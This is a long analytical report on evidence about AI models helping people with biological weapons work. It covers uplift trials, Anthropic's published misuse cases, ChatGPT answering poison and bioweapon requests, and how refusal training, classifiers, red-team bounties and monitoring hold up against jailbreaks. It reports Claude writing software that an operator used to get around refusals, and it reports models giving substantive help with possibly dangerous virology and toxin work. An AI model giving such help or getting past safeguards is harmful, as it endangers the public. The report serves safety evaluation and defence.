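A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. It depends on the number of participants and on how often people succeed without help. The simplest estimate treats the difference between two success rates as following a normal (bell-shaped) curve. With $n$ people in each group, the smallest increase that a one-sided 5 percent test will detect four times in five is

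$$p_1 - p_0 = (1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}$$

where $p_0$ is the success rate with the internet and $p_1$ is the success rate with AI. The figure 1.645 comes from the 5 percent limit on false alarms, and 0.842 comes from the wish to succeed four times in five.

For the Active Site trial, $p_0$ is 0.066 and $n$ is about 76. The equation balances when $p_1$ is about 0.20, since the square root is then 0.054, and 2.487 times 0.054 is 0.134. So for the trial to have a good chance of detecting an effect, AI would have had to roughly triple the completion rate, from 6.6 percent to about 20 percent, or from five successes in the AI group to about 15.

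By the same approximation, the trial would have missed a doubling of the rate about six times in ten. To detect a doubling four times in five, Active Site would have needed about 250 people in each group. Hong and colleagues' own calculation agrees fairly well. It gives the trial a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When success is rare, they are close to the success rate itself.)

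Based on pilot work, the researchers expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish, and their sample was large enough to give them a 90 percent chance of detecting a gap that wide. Subject experts and experienced forecasters also guessed too high, at 12 and 27 percent. The core tasks were much harder than any of them had assumed.

The interval for the primary outcome is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that AI made no difference. It would be a mistake to tell the public that researchers found that chatbots don't help novices make viruses.

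The trial does provide good evidence against the more alarming claim that mid-2025 models could reliably turn a beginner into a competent virologist within eight weeks. That evidence doesn't depend on the comparison between groups. Four of the 77 novices with AI succeeded, so the underlying completion rate for such novices is probably between 2 and 13 percent. Most of them failed at harmless versions of the tasks, in a laboratory that someone else had equipped.

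Yet a few people in each group did succeed. Five people with no AI and hardly any training completed the core tasks using little more than search engines and videos. The low success rate is less reassuring if many people might try, and a trial cannot measure how many would. But completing these tasks falls well short of making a weapon. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project, and Hong and colleagues had simplified some of the work.

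### Tasks on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on tasks that people can finish at a desk. The study came from SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI developers. It covered eight sets of written questions and computer tasks, including the VCT, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. People in the AI group could use several models at once and compare their answers.

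Zhang and colleagues found that novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent without AI to just over 17 percent with it, a large gain that made it roughly three and a half times as high. They describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95 percent interval, 2.63 to 6.87). The average score rose from 5.1 percent to 27.7 percent on the VCT and from 10.4 percent to 41.3 percent on questions about human pathogens.

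For four of the question sets, Zhang and colleagues also had scores from experts who could use the internet but not AI. Novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four, including the VCT and the questions about human pathogens. The experts did better only in general molecular biology, where they scored 32.5 percent and the novices 25.3 percent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the time limit may explain some of the novices' advantage.

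The models often scored higher alone than novices did using AI. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2 percent by itself, about twice what the novices got with AI. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical research, the best model scored 60.5 percent and novices with AI scored 42.2. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, where novices with AI scored 27.8 percent and the best model scored 21.1. But a few participants had found questions from that set online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early, so the result isn't good evidence that novices can improve on the models' own answers.

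AI made no clear difference on one long virology design task, where the control group scored 58.2 percent and the AI group 53.4 percent. Both groups had received the published paper that documented the method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI had less to contribute because participants had to read the right source rather than search for it. The result is hard to interpret because the researchers also accidentally left a required part of the instructions out of the participants' version, and the models sometimes refused to help.

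Zhang and colleagues had less control over who did what than Active Site had. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered all the written questions, alternating between having AI and not having it. Comparing each person with themselves cancels out differences in ability, but alternation isn't random assignment, and something learned from a model on one question could help with the next. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds took the longer computer tasks, usually one each, with random assignment. Some participants had tested or prompted language models before, so they may have got more out of them than typical beginners would.

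The study's evidence doesn't fully support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that current protections hardly reduce dangerous use. About 90 percent of the AI users gave no sign of difficulty in overcoming the models' safeguards, but the VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so models should be less likely to refuse its questions than a real attacker's requests. Participants who didn't mention a refusal may also never have asked for anything that would trigger one.

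### Why the results differ

The models don't explain the gap, because participants in both studies used leading systems from the first eight months of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

The gap is partly due to the studies using different measures. The 4.16 is a ratio of odds, while the 1.4 from the laboratory is a ratio of success rates. At a baseline accuracy of 5 percent, Zhang and colleagues' interval converts to about 2.4 to 5.3 times the success rate. Hong and colleagues' interval for a typical task has an upper limit of 2.62, so the two ranges just overlap, though the best estimates are still far apart.

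The outcomes also differ. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each correct answer, but Active Site's primary outcome required success at three difficult tasks in a row. A person who improved a great deal at two of them but failed the third counted as a failure. This is why AI appears to help more in the partial laboratory results than in the headline result. Partial progress may matter for an attacker with more than eight weeks, who might finish the remaining steps in the extra time. But beginners may get permanently stuck at the later steps, and the trial was too short to tell.

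Laboratory tasks also require physical work. When a task is a written question, a model can supply the entire answer and the novice only has to pass it on. Four in five of the AI users in Zhang and colleagues' study said they got direct answers to key questions. In a laboratory, even a novice with correct instructions has to carry them out by hand, notice when something has gone wrong, and start again.

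Beginners are also not very good at using the models. In Active Site's trial, people in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, yet 40 percent of them never uploaded a photograph, even though a picture of a failing experiment is an obvious thing to show an adviser. It isn't clear that more use would have helped, since neither the amount of AI use nor the number of uploaded images predicted success at growing cells.

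Novices can also go wrong by trusting a model too little. Most of the AI users in Zhang and colleagues' study tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring makes sense on a written test where the model knows more than the user, but it could be disastrous in a laboratory if the model is wrong.

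The models were often wrong in the laboratory, frequently giving incorrect sequences and recommending unsuitable materials for the DNA assembly task. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An expert might have noticed the errors. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but got the list of materials right at about the same rate.

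### How much depends on tacit knowledge

Some laboratory evidence supports the widespread expectation that tacit knowledge would be the main obstacle for novices. Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because a video can show how to hold a tool or what healthy cells look like. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI also lost confidence in its usefulness, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

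By contrast, experts had expected the cell-growing task to be hard for beginners, because people normally learn sterile technique and the visual signs of healthy cells from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without a mentor or AI. In Anthropic's earlier eight-person pilot, everyone did surprisingly well with or without Claude, and Anthropic concluded that tacit knowledge might be less of a bottleneck than many had suggested. The pilot was too small to show much alone, but the larger trial makes that conclusion more plausible, at least for basic skills.

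The AI group had no advantage in DNA assembly, where much of the difficulty lay in choosing the right sequences and materials. A better model could have supplied this explicit knowledge in writing. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. It also reports that 2026 models give more accurate advice, including on choices that a mid-2025 model got wrong.

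If bad advice held the AI group back, a newer model might produce a larger uplift. But Rodriguez and colleagues measured the quality of the advice, and nobody tried following the improved version in a lab. Better advice might help more people complete DNA assembly, but they might then fail at the next core task, producing the virus. Or it might remove the main obstacle, in which case the 2025 result is already out of date.

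In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, three SecureBio scientists draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026). They argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational skills, and that biosecurity specialists risk relying too heavily on attackers' inexperience. The Active Site trial partly supports them, since beginners learned one such skill fairly often. But so few people completed all three core tasks that inexperience clearly still stops most beginners, at least for a while. It would be unwise to rely on this permanently, because people can practise and models improve.

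These trials do not test the broader barriers that Ouagrham-Gormley found in state weapons programmes, such as poor management and isolation caused by secrecy. Participants in the Active Site trial had more paid time and working equipment than an attacker would have, and they had no reason to hide. In this respect, the trial probably makes the work look easier than it would be for an attacker.

### The trials that are missing

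No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, so the best evidence on how much AI helps beginners with practical work comes from systems that are more than a year old. Developers have released several generations since.

Timing is a large part of the reason. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, another of the trial's senior authors points out that a developer often has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. In Active Site's trial, the participants' work alone took eight weeks, during which four new frontier models came out. Preparation took much longer, and a team of four worked on the trial for more than a year.

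Money was less of an obstacle than one might expect. The trial cost $1.9 million, while he estimates that the VCT cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. A benchmark is much cheaper to repeat, but he argues that this advantage shrinks when models pass the expert level within months and the results can no longer be used to rule anything out. People who can run such a trial are scarcer than money. Most of the trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model for the same participants to use is fairly easy.

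He proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year, alongside the quicker tests that developers run on each model. A trial could show whether a given benchmark score corresponds to real help with lab work, and developers could use that to interpret the next few models' scores. The result of the 2025 trial surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had tried to predict it, and it has already led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents' views on biological risk converged when they learned the outcome and saw one another's forecasts.

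The proposal depends on developers being able to correct a mistake after release. A company that runs its own model can tighten the safeguards if a trial shows that the model helps people more than expected. But nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so trial results that arrive six months after release come too late. The METR post also urges developers to build and test safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good safeguards take months to develop.

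A trial can also understate what a model makes possible, because it tests the model with particular people over a few weeks. Users may later get better at asking questions, or other companies may build tools that make the model easier to use. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. This is a strong reason not to let a single null result outweigh all the other evidence, though it would be just as wrong to assume that every null result hides a real danger.

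The other large gap is that the published laboratory trials all tested novices. People with some scientific skill could give a model better instructions and catch more of its errors. Anthropic's exercises with biologists suggest that models can help such people plan, but the exercises ended with a written plan. A laboratory version would be much harder to run, because skilled participants are difficult to recruit and success is hard to define when the task is to invent something rather than follow an established method. It would also need closer oversight, since a successful team might produce knowledge that nobody should publish.

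## Misuse seen on AI companies' own platforms

The published laboratory trials left out trained scientists, but these scientists also use AI models, and the companies that run the models can see much of what they ask for. Company records cover real users pursuing their own aims, though they can't measure uplift because they have no control group.

### From a flag to a ban

A company may first notice possible misuse when a classifier blocks a request. Staff can then check where the user seems to work, what else the account has asked for, and whether it has links to accounts the company has already banned. If they conclude that the user broke the rules, they close the account and may alert other developers or the authorities. Investigators can also start from a group of users and search their past activity.

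People have to do the second stage because most users a classifier flags are likely to be harmless. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people use a model for biology and 100 of them mean harm. A classifier that flags 95 percent of those 100 and 0.5 percent of everyone else will flag 95 dangerous users and about 5,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 2 percent of the flagged users mean harm, even though the classifier is rarely wrong about any one user.

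Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes one such investigation. In May 2026 a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The proposed work would have made a virus more harmful. The classifier appeared to have blocked every exchange, but Anthropic investigated anyway because the work was to take place at a military research institute. It found an unauthorised platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Many of them were virologists, some with military ties.

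Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks involved, and shared its findings with government authorities and the other affected AI developers, but the operator returned within days.

### Anthropic's five cases

The military institute's application is one of five biological cases that Anthropic chose to publish. All five involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

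| Case and user | What Claude did | Reason for concern | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military institute: virologists using an unauthorised platform | Gave no help with the blocked application, but later edited research documents | The proposal aimed to make a virus more harmful | Similar research can support vaccines and treatments |
| Pandemic virus: a researcher with credible institutional ties | Helped with planning, data analysis and editing for several weeks | The planned experiments could produce a virus with greater pandemic potential | The plan was at a very early stage |
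| One-hour application: a customer of an unauthorised reseller | Drafted a complete grant application | A state-associated laboratory planned to study how live viruses disable immune defences | The work focused on weakening the virus |
| Toxin collection: a researcher in a state-supported programme | Helped build a database of toxins and software to design new ones | The software could also produce paralysing toxins | The stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines |
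| Toxin redesign: a researcher in a national programme | Helped redesign toxins and write progress reports | The user told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague | The user described most of the work as therapeutic |

The help ranged from clerical work to something closer to research. The researcher in the pandemic virus case exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but Anthropic's classifiers kept the work on two of its weakest models, and the company estimates that the uplift was limited. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 wrote the entire one-hour application, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. This must have saved the applicant a good deal of time, but it may not have given them any new ability, since someone with access to a high-containment laboratory could presumably have written a grant application without Claude.

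The classifiers did not interfere with most of the help Claude gave in the last three cases. Anthropic had designed them mainly to stop novices from making known weapons. The company has concluded that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through trusted access, which limits them to vetted users.

Some of Anthropic's conclusions go slightly beyond its evidence. It cites the pandemic virus case as evidence that laboratories are actively developing the skills and materials to create such viruses, but also says that this researcher's plan was in its very early phases. Anthropic based its claim about materials on labels and descriptions in the user's data, which suggested that the research group probably had samples of the virus. This inference is reasonable, but nobody outside the company has publicly confirmed it.

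The evidence in the military institute's case is also ambiguous. The later documents that Claude edited described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function. The scientists may have chosen that description to make alarming work sound safer, or the work may have been less alarming than the proposal.

None of the five biological cases is an attack or a confirmed weapons project. Anthropic saw plans, analyses, software and paperwork, but no weapon and no attempt to build one. The evidence is stronger in Anthropic's section on conventional weapons, where its investigators followed a group in Yemen from writing guidance software to test-firing a rocket. Within hours, the group was asking Claude why the test had failed.

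### The difficulty of reading intent

Anthropic treats the scientists' efforts to get around its access controls as a warning sign. These efforts are good evidence of demand for American models but much weaker evidence of harmful purpose. A scientist in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude has to evade the controls to use it at all, whether for work on vaccines or weapons, so evasion does little to show which users are dangerous.

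The instruction to keep the toxins' identities vague is harder to explain innocently, because it concerns the user's research rather than the user's location. But scientists sometimes have ordinary reasons to keep unpublished or government-funded research secret. Anthropic closed the accounts in both toxin cases for breaking its rules on supported regions, which it could establish without determining what the toxins were for.

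A user may not know the purpose of their work either. Anthropic points to the Soviet organisation Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work. A scientist in such a programme could answer every question about their intentions truthfully and still be helping to make a weapon. In a case like that, the user's institution is better evidence of the purpose than the conversation, which is why Anthropic gave so much weight to the military institute.

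Open statements of malice are easier to act on, but Anthropic argues that they tend to come from less sophisticated users. This is plausible. However, if innocent-looking research can be a sign of sophistication, almost any research can look suspicious, so investigators need some independent reason to doubt it.

### Why the cases give no rate of misuse

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had "notable dual-use potential", but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

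The search can't show how common misuse is. Anthropic selected the activity by institution, so the figure doesn't cover lone individuals, or groups in countries where it does offer Claude. It also leaves out scientists whose affiliation Anthropic failed to recognise. There were about 70 such efforts in those 30 days if the company recognises half of them, and about 700 if it recognises one in 20. Anthropic can't measure that fraction from its own records, because the efforts it missed aren't labelled in them.

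The five detailed cases are even less suitable for estimating a rate, because Anthropic picked the most notable examples it had found. None of them involved Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. Stronger safeguards may have kept such users away from those models, or Anthropic may not have detected them.

A company also sees only the part of a project done with its own models. If one developer refuses a question, the user can take it to another, and in the military institute's case the platform did this for its users. Each developer then has a record of only some of the work, and if the user moves to a downloaded model, nobody has a record of the rest.

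### How outsiders read the cases

Two biosecurity experts who read Anthropic's findings before publication took them seriously. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Andrew Weber, a former US assistant defence secretary responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the cases gave real-world support to the concern that bad actors were covertly using AI.

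Weber's description goes beyond what Anthropic claims. Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Volz that the company did not know whether the military institute's research "was meant to be weaponised". Weber believes that Russia, China and North Korea still have illegal weapons programmes, which gives him reason to suspect state-linked scientists. But Anthropic did not name the countries involved, so readers can't check whether that reason applies to these people.

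Some news reports blurred the same distinction. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said outright that researchers had used the models to develop such weapons. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* described all 35 research efforts as potentially concerning, though Anthropic had called most of them ordinary. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* was too cautious. Anthropic had written that tests of models can't demonstrate real-world use, and the article applied that caveat to the five cases.

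Other people doubted the whole account. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes a social media user who complained that Anthropic had made more claims "that cannot be verified". He also notes accusations that AI companies spread panic to show how powerful their models are. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see it. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that the company was planning to sell shares to the public in the autumn. The cases also support Anthropic's argument for restricting advanced biology to vetted users.

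Yet several of the details are embarrassing for Anthropic. It admits that a banned operator returned within days, that one of its strongest models wrote a worrying application in an hour, and that Claude wrote much of the software the same operator used to get around its refusals. A company inventing a story about its own vigilance would probably have left these details out, so the basic facts are fairly credible. The interpretation of the scientists' motives is more doubtful, as Anthropic concedes.

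### Requests to ChatGPT

Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. Volz likewise notes that earlier examples came mostly from research settings. Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* describes examples of this kind, in which scientists tested the chatbots themselves.

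The best-known evidence about OpenAI's users came from a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report, not from the company. The newspaper reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons, according to Pearl's (2026) *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests concerned poisons. People familiar with the matter said that employees had described some of ChatGPT's instructions as simple enough for a high school student, and that experts who later reviewed the conversations had judged some of them "deadly accurate".

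These users seem very different from the scientists in Anthropic's cases. Many asked openly for something harmful, and nothing suggests that they had much training. The trials with beginners showed that an accurate answer doesn't necessarily enable an untrained person to act on it. But those trials concerned virology, and some poisons may take far less skill to make, so the results are less reassuring about most of these requests. Pearl doubts that chatbots add much at present and thinks that reliable books are probably more dangerous.

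OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, and employees kept finding problematic answers after its release. The company still lowered the model's risk rating that autumn. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers.

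The *Journal*'s account relies heavily on unnamed sources, and its figure of "hundreds" is hard to interpret without knowing how many people asked similar questions for harmless reasons. Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok also received similar requests, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. But CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) says some of the attempts on other companies' chatbots may have been tests of the safeguards.

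Other recent disclosures by AI companies deal with different kinds of misuse. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* covers an October 2026 report in which OpenAI described covert propaganda campaigns. According to Anthropic, Google has published a tracker of attempts to copy models' abilities. Anthropic also cites international compliance assessments that raise concerns about weapons research in the country where the toxin collection originated. These give Anthropic's suspicion some outside support, though they concern the country and not this researcher.

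### Privacy, secrecy and checking

OpenAI banned the users in the *Journal*'s report but did not notify the authorities. It says it contacts law enforcement when it identifies an imminent and credible risk of harm, IBTimes UK reports, and US law does not generally require more. Antena 3's *Chatboții AI știu să creeze arme biologice letale*, a Romanian account of the *Journal*'s investigation, describes the most troubling example. A user asked how to make a poison, received detailed instructions, and then said they intended to kill their parents. OpenAI also suspended that account without telling the authorities. It may have had reason to think the threat was empty, but a stated plan to kill particular people seems a strong case for letting the police decide.

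OpenAI's staff have disagreed about when to report users to law enforcement. The company typically refers 15 to 30 cases a year, covering violent users of all kinds, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a brief summary of another *Journal* report. Some employees wanted more referrals, while the legal team argued for protecting users' privacy. The legal team's concern was reasonable, because a company that referred everyone its classifier flagged would report more than 50 innocent people for each dangerous one in the invented example above.

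Privacy also limits what a company can notice, because investigators can't review conversations that the company didn't keep. Anthropic therefore wants providers to retain some data on advanced biological work. It adds that researchers inadvertently disclose secrets with defensive value, and that learning of them early could lead to policy action or even law enforcement. A government would welcome such information, but a vaccine researcher with unpublished results might object that the company could read them and pass them on.

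Anthropic published too little about the biological cases for outsiders to test whether the work was as worrying as the company thought. It withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries because identification could expose people to harm, and it left out most of the scientific detail. Both decisions are sensible, particularly when the people may be innocent. For some of its other investigations, Anthropic released technical traces that outside specialists can examine, such as web domains and network addresses, but it released nothing comparable for the biological cases. Weber and Monarez reviewed the report, which is a weaker check than reading the conversations behind it.

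A company could let independent biologists read those conversations in confidence and publish their conclusions, including any disagreement with the company. It could also publish how many users its classifiers flagged, how many accounts its staff investigated, and how many cases it referred to the authorities. These totals would not identify anyone or help an attacker. Anthropic's report does not give them for biology, so readers can't tell whether its five cases came from ten investigations or several thousand.

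## How well safeguards on company-run models work

Banning an account, as Anthropic did in its September cases, is a late step. Before that, a company that runs its own model can train the model to refuse, check requests and answers automatically, look for patterns across conversations, and limit who may use the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) gives the usual argument for combining these safeguards, which is that each is imperfect but an attacker gets through only if all of them fail.

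Layered safeguards work well if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three safeguards each miss one dangerous request in ten. If their failures are independent, one dangerous request in 1,000 gets past all three. If all three miss the same requests, one in ten gets through, the same as with a single safeguard.

### Training the model to refuse

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests in two stages. They first train it on examples of good behaviour, including refusals. Then people compare pairs of its answers, and further training rewards the model for the kind they prefer. By July 2025, every member of the forum mentioned both methods in its safety framework.

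Refusal training mainly protects against people who ask openly, as many of the ChatGPT users in the *Wall Street Journal*'s report did, and who give up when the model refuses. It doesn't remove the knowledge, so a more determined user can look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets round a model's safeguards. Universal jailbreaks are the most worrying kind because they work on most of the dangerous questions in a field and could support a whole project. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), highly effective universal jailbreaks are already public for most models that lack classifiers. Anthropic therefore used refusal training as the main safeguard only for its weaker models, which it thought could add little to the risk of a catastrophe.

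### Checking requests and answers

Classifiers are a defence against novices who seek help repeatedly. Anthropic expects that a person without expertise would need dozens of good answers over weeks or months, because making a biological weapon is slow and complex. If so, one dangerous answer that gets past the classifiers matters much less than a universal jailbreak. Anthropic concedes that someone might instead get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help, and it is less confident in its safeguards for that case.

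The first version of Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had two classifiers, one that checked the request and one that checked the answer as the model wrote it. To train them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a set of rules about permitted and forbidden content, and used it to generate artificial examples. When the threat changes, the company can rewrite the rules and retrain the classifiers.

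That system was expensive. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that it added 23 percent to computing costs and refused 0.38 percent of real traffic. They work at Anthropic, and their successor system does most of its checking with a much cheaper tool called a linear probe. As a model writes, it produces long lists of internal numbers. The probe turns these into an estimate of the probability that the exchange is harmful:

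$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b)$$

Here $h_t$ is the list of the model's internal numbers after the $t$-th piece of text, $w$ and $b$ are values learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The system averages the probe's scores over neighbouring pieces of text so that one odd word doesn't trigger a block. The probe adds almost no computation because the model already computes the internal numbers.

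If the probe's score is high, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, which reads the request and the answer together because an answer can look harmless on its own. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55 percent) and the classifier's (45 percent). Combining a probe with a classifier works better than combining two ordinary classifiers because their mistakes overlap less.

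Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to attack four designs. Each tester tried to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. The table records a serious failure when an attack got answers to more than five of the questions, each scoring at least half as high for detail as an unprotected model's answer.

| Design | Serious failures | Attempts | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
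|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate checks on request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier (final design) | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in cost. The 40-fold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues advertise is relative to the expensive second design. Relative to the older design, it is about 29-fold, still enough to change whether a company can afford to check everything.

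Most of the fall in refusals, from 0.38 percent to 0.05 percent, seems to come from something other than the new design. The version of the older design that Cunningham and colleagues built for this comparison refused only 0.073 percent, and the final design refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones. The 0.05 percent figure comes from a month in which the system ran alongside real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it doesn't apply to the much broader blocking that Anthropic later introduced for stronger models.

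The evidence that the final design is harder to break is encouraging but weak, because it rests on a single failure. If the older and final designs were equally easy to break per attempt, the final one would still have no more than one of the 14 failures about 15 percent of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between rounds. Stronger evidence is that nobody, in about 1,700 hours of trying, got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. Determined testers still find failures, and specialists outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, though it took substantial effort and automated tools.

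A successful attack may also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues measured this for two attacks on the older design by giving Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions. It normally answered 74 percent correctly, but only 49 percent under one attack and 32 percent under the other. Either attack would leave a novice who can't recognise mistakes in a poor position. But the difference between the two suggests that somebody could find another attack that reduces accuracy less.

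### Who tests the safeguards

Anthropic runs a permanent version of these tests as a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses. It offers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and an average of more than 100 people a month have taken part since May 2025. Payments rise with the number of questions an attack works on, so testers have a reason to report partial successes.

A bounty works only if the finder would rather sell to the company than to someone else. Anthropic therefore hires firms to look for jailbreaks on sale in hidden parts of the internet. As of February 2026, it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak for these classifiers. It acknowledged that finding none in private spaces might mean only that its contractors hadn't gotten in.

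Jailbreaks have taken longer to fix than to find. Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent of those that testers reported privately, but the fixes took longer than it had hoped. It had earlier predicted that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. At that rate, an attacker would have access for at most 9 to 18 days of a 90-day project. The record so far is better than the prediction, but the prediction was reassuring only if an attacker needs help throughout the project.

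Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for attacking various versions of the classifiers, but they don't report those results separately. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* that CAISI's researchers agree its safeguards against cyberattacks are "extraordinarily strong". Its September 2026 announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, describes outside attempts to break the new model's cybersecurity protections but gives no matching result for biology. Praise for the cybersecurity classifiers shouldn't be treated as evidence about the biology classifiers, because each set has different rules and training examples.

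According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also checks conversations in two stages, but its first stage is simpler and only detects whether a conversation is about biology. Those that are go to a second classifier that uses more computing power. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists the company's other layers, including monitoring, enforcement and expert attempts to break the safeguards. The company says outside groups test its models before release, but the announcement contains no failure rates like those in the table.

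### Why most alarms are false

The earlier example of flagged users assumed that 100 people in a million meant harm. Suppose instead that only one conversation in a million is malicious, and that a classifier catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.000001}{0.95 \times 0.000001 + 0.001 \times 0.999999} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}050}$$

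A million conversations would produce about 1,000 false alarms and, on average, slightly less than one correct alarm. Catching every malicious conversation would barely help, because still only about one alarm in 1,000 would be correct. Reducing false alarms to 0.01 percent of harmless conversations would help far more, making about one alarm in 106 correct.

A company can tolerate those odds when a flag only blocks an answer, but people have to review flagged conversations before the company bans or reports anyone. With ten million conversations a day, the same classifier would flag about 10,000. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours of work every day to find nine or ten malicious conversations.

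A second automatic check can make human review manageable. If it clears 99 percent of the false alarms and keeps 95 percent of the real cases, about one in 12 conversations that reach a reviewer is malicious. This works only if the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. The reviewers also need to know some biology.

False alarms affect some users more than others, so a low overall refusal rate can still mean frequent refusals for biologists. Suppose a model refuses 0.05 percent of all requests, or one in 2,000, and that biology requests make up 1 percent of the total and account for all the refusals. One biology request in 20 would then be refused, and the rate for a virologist would probably be higher. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so scientists, the users most likely to do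 useful work with the model, are interrupted most often.

### Watching accounts over time

Monitoring across conversations is meant to catch patient users, including trained groups, whose requests may look suspicious only when viewed together. But virologists ask about viruses every day, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that it is hard to define a suspicious pattern without invading people's privacy or flagging ordinary research.

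In 2025, Anthropic described running slower, more accurate classifiers over finished conversations, partly to discover which jailbreaks people were using. By February 2026, it had given this monitoring lower priority because the results weren't useful enough to act on. Its September misuse cases suggest that staff can learn more by following up a warning than by running another automated pass, since they discovered the wider operation behind the military institute's application only when they investigated.

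Anthropic's new system for businesses will soon keep their data in cloud storage they control, and by default the customer, not Anthropic, will carry out any human review. This arrangement protects trade secrets and should work against one rogue employee in an honest company, but it is much weaker if the company itself is the danger. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the newest Fable model with no data retention.

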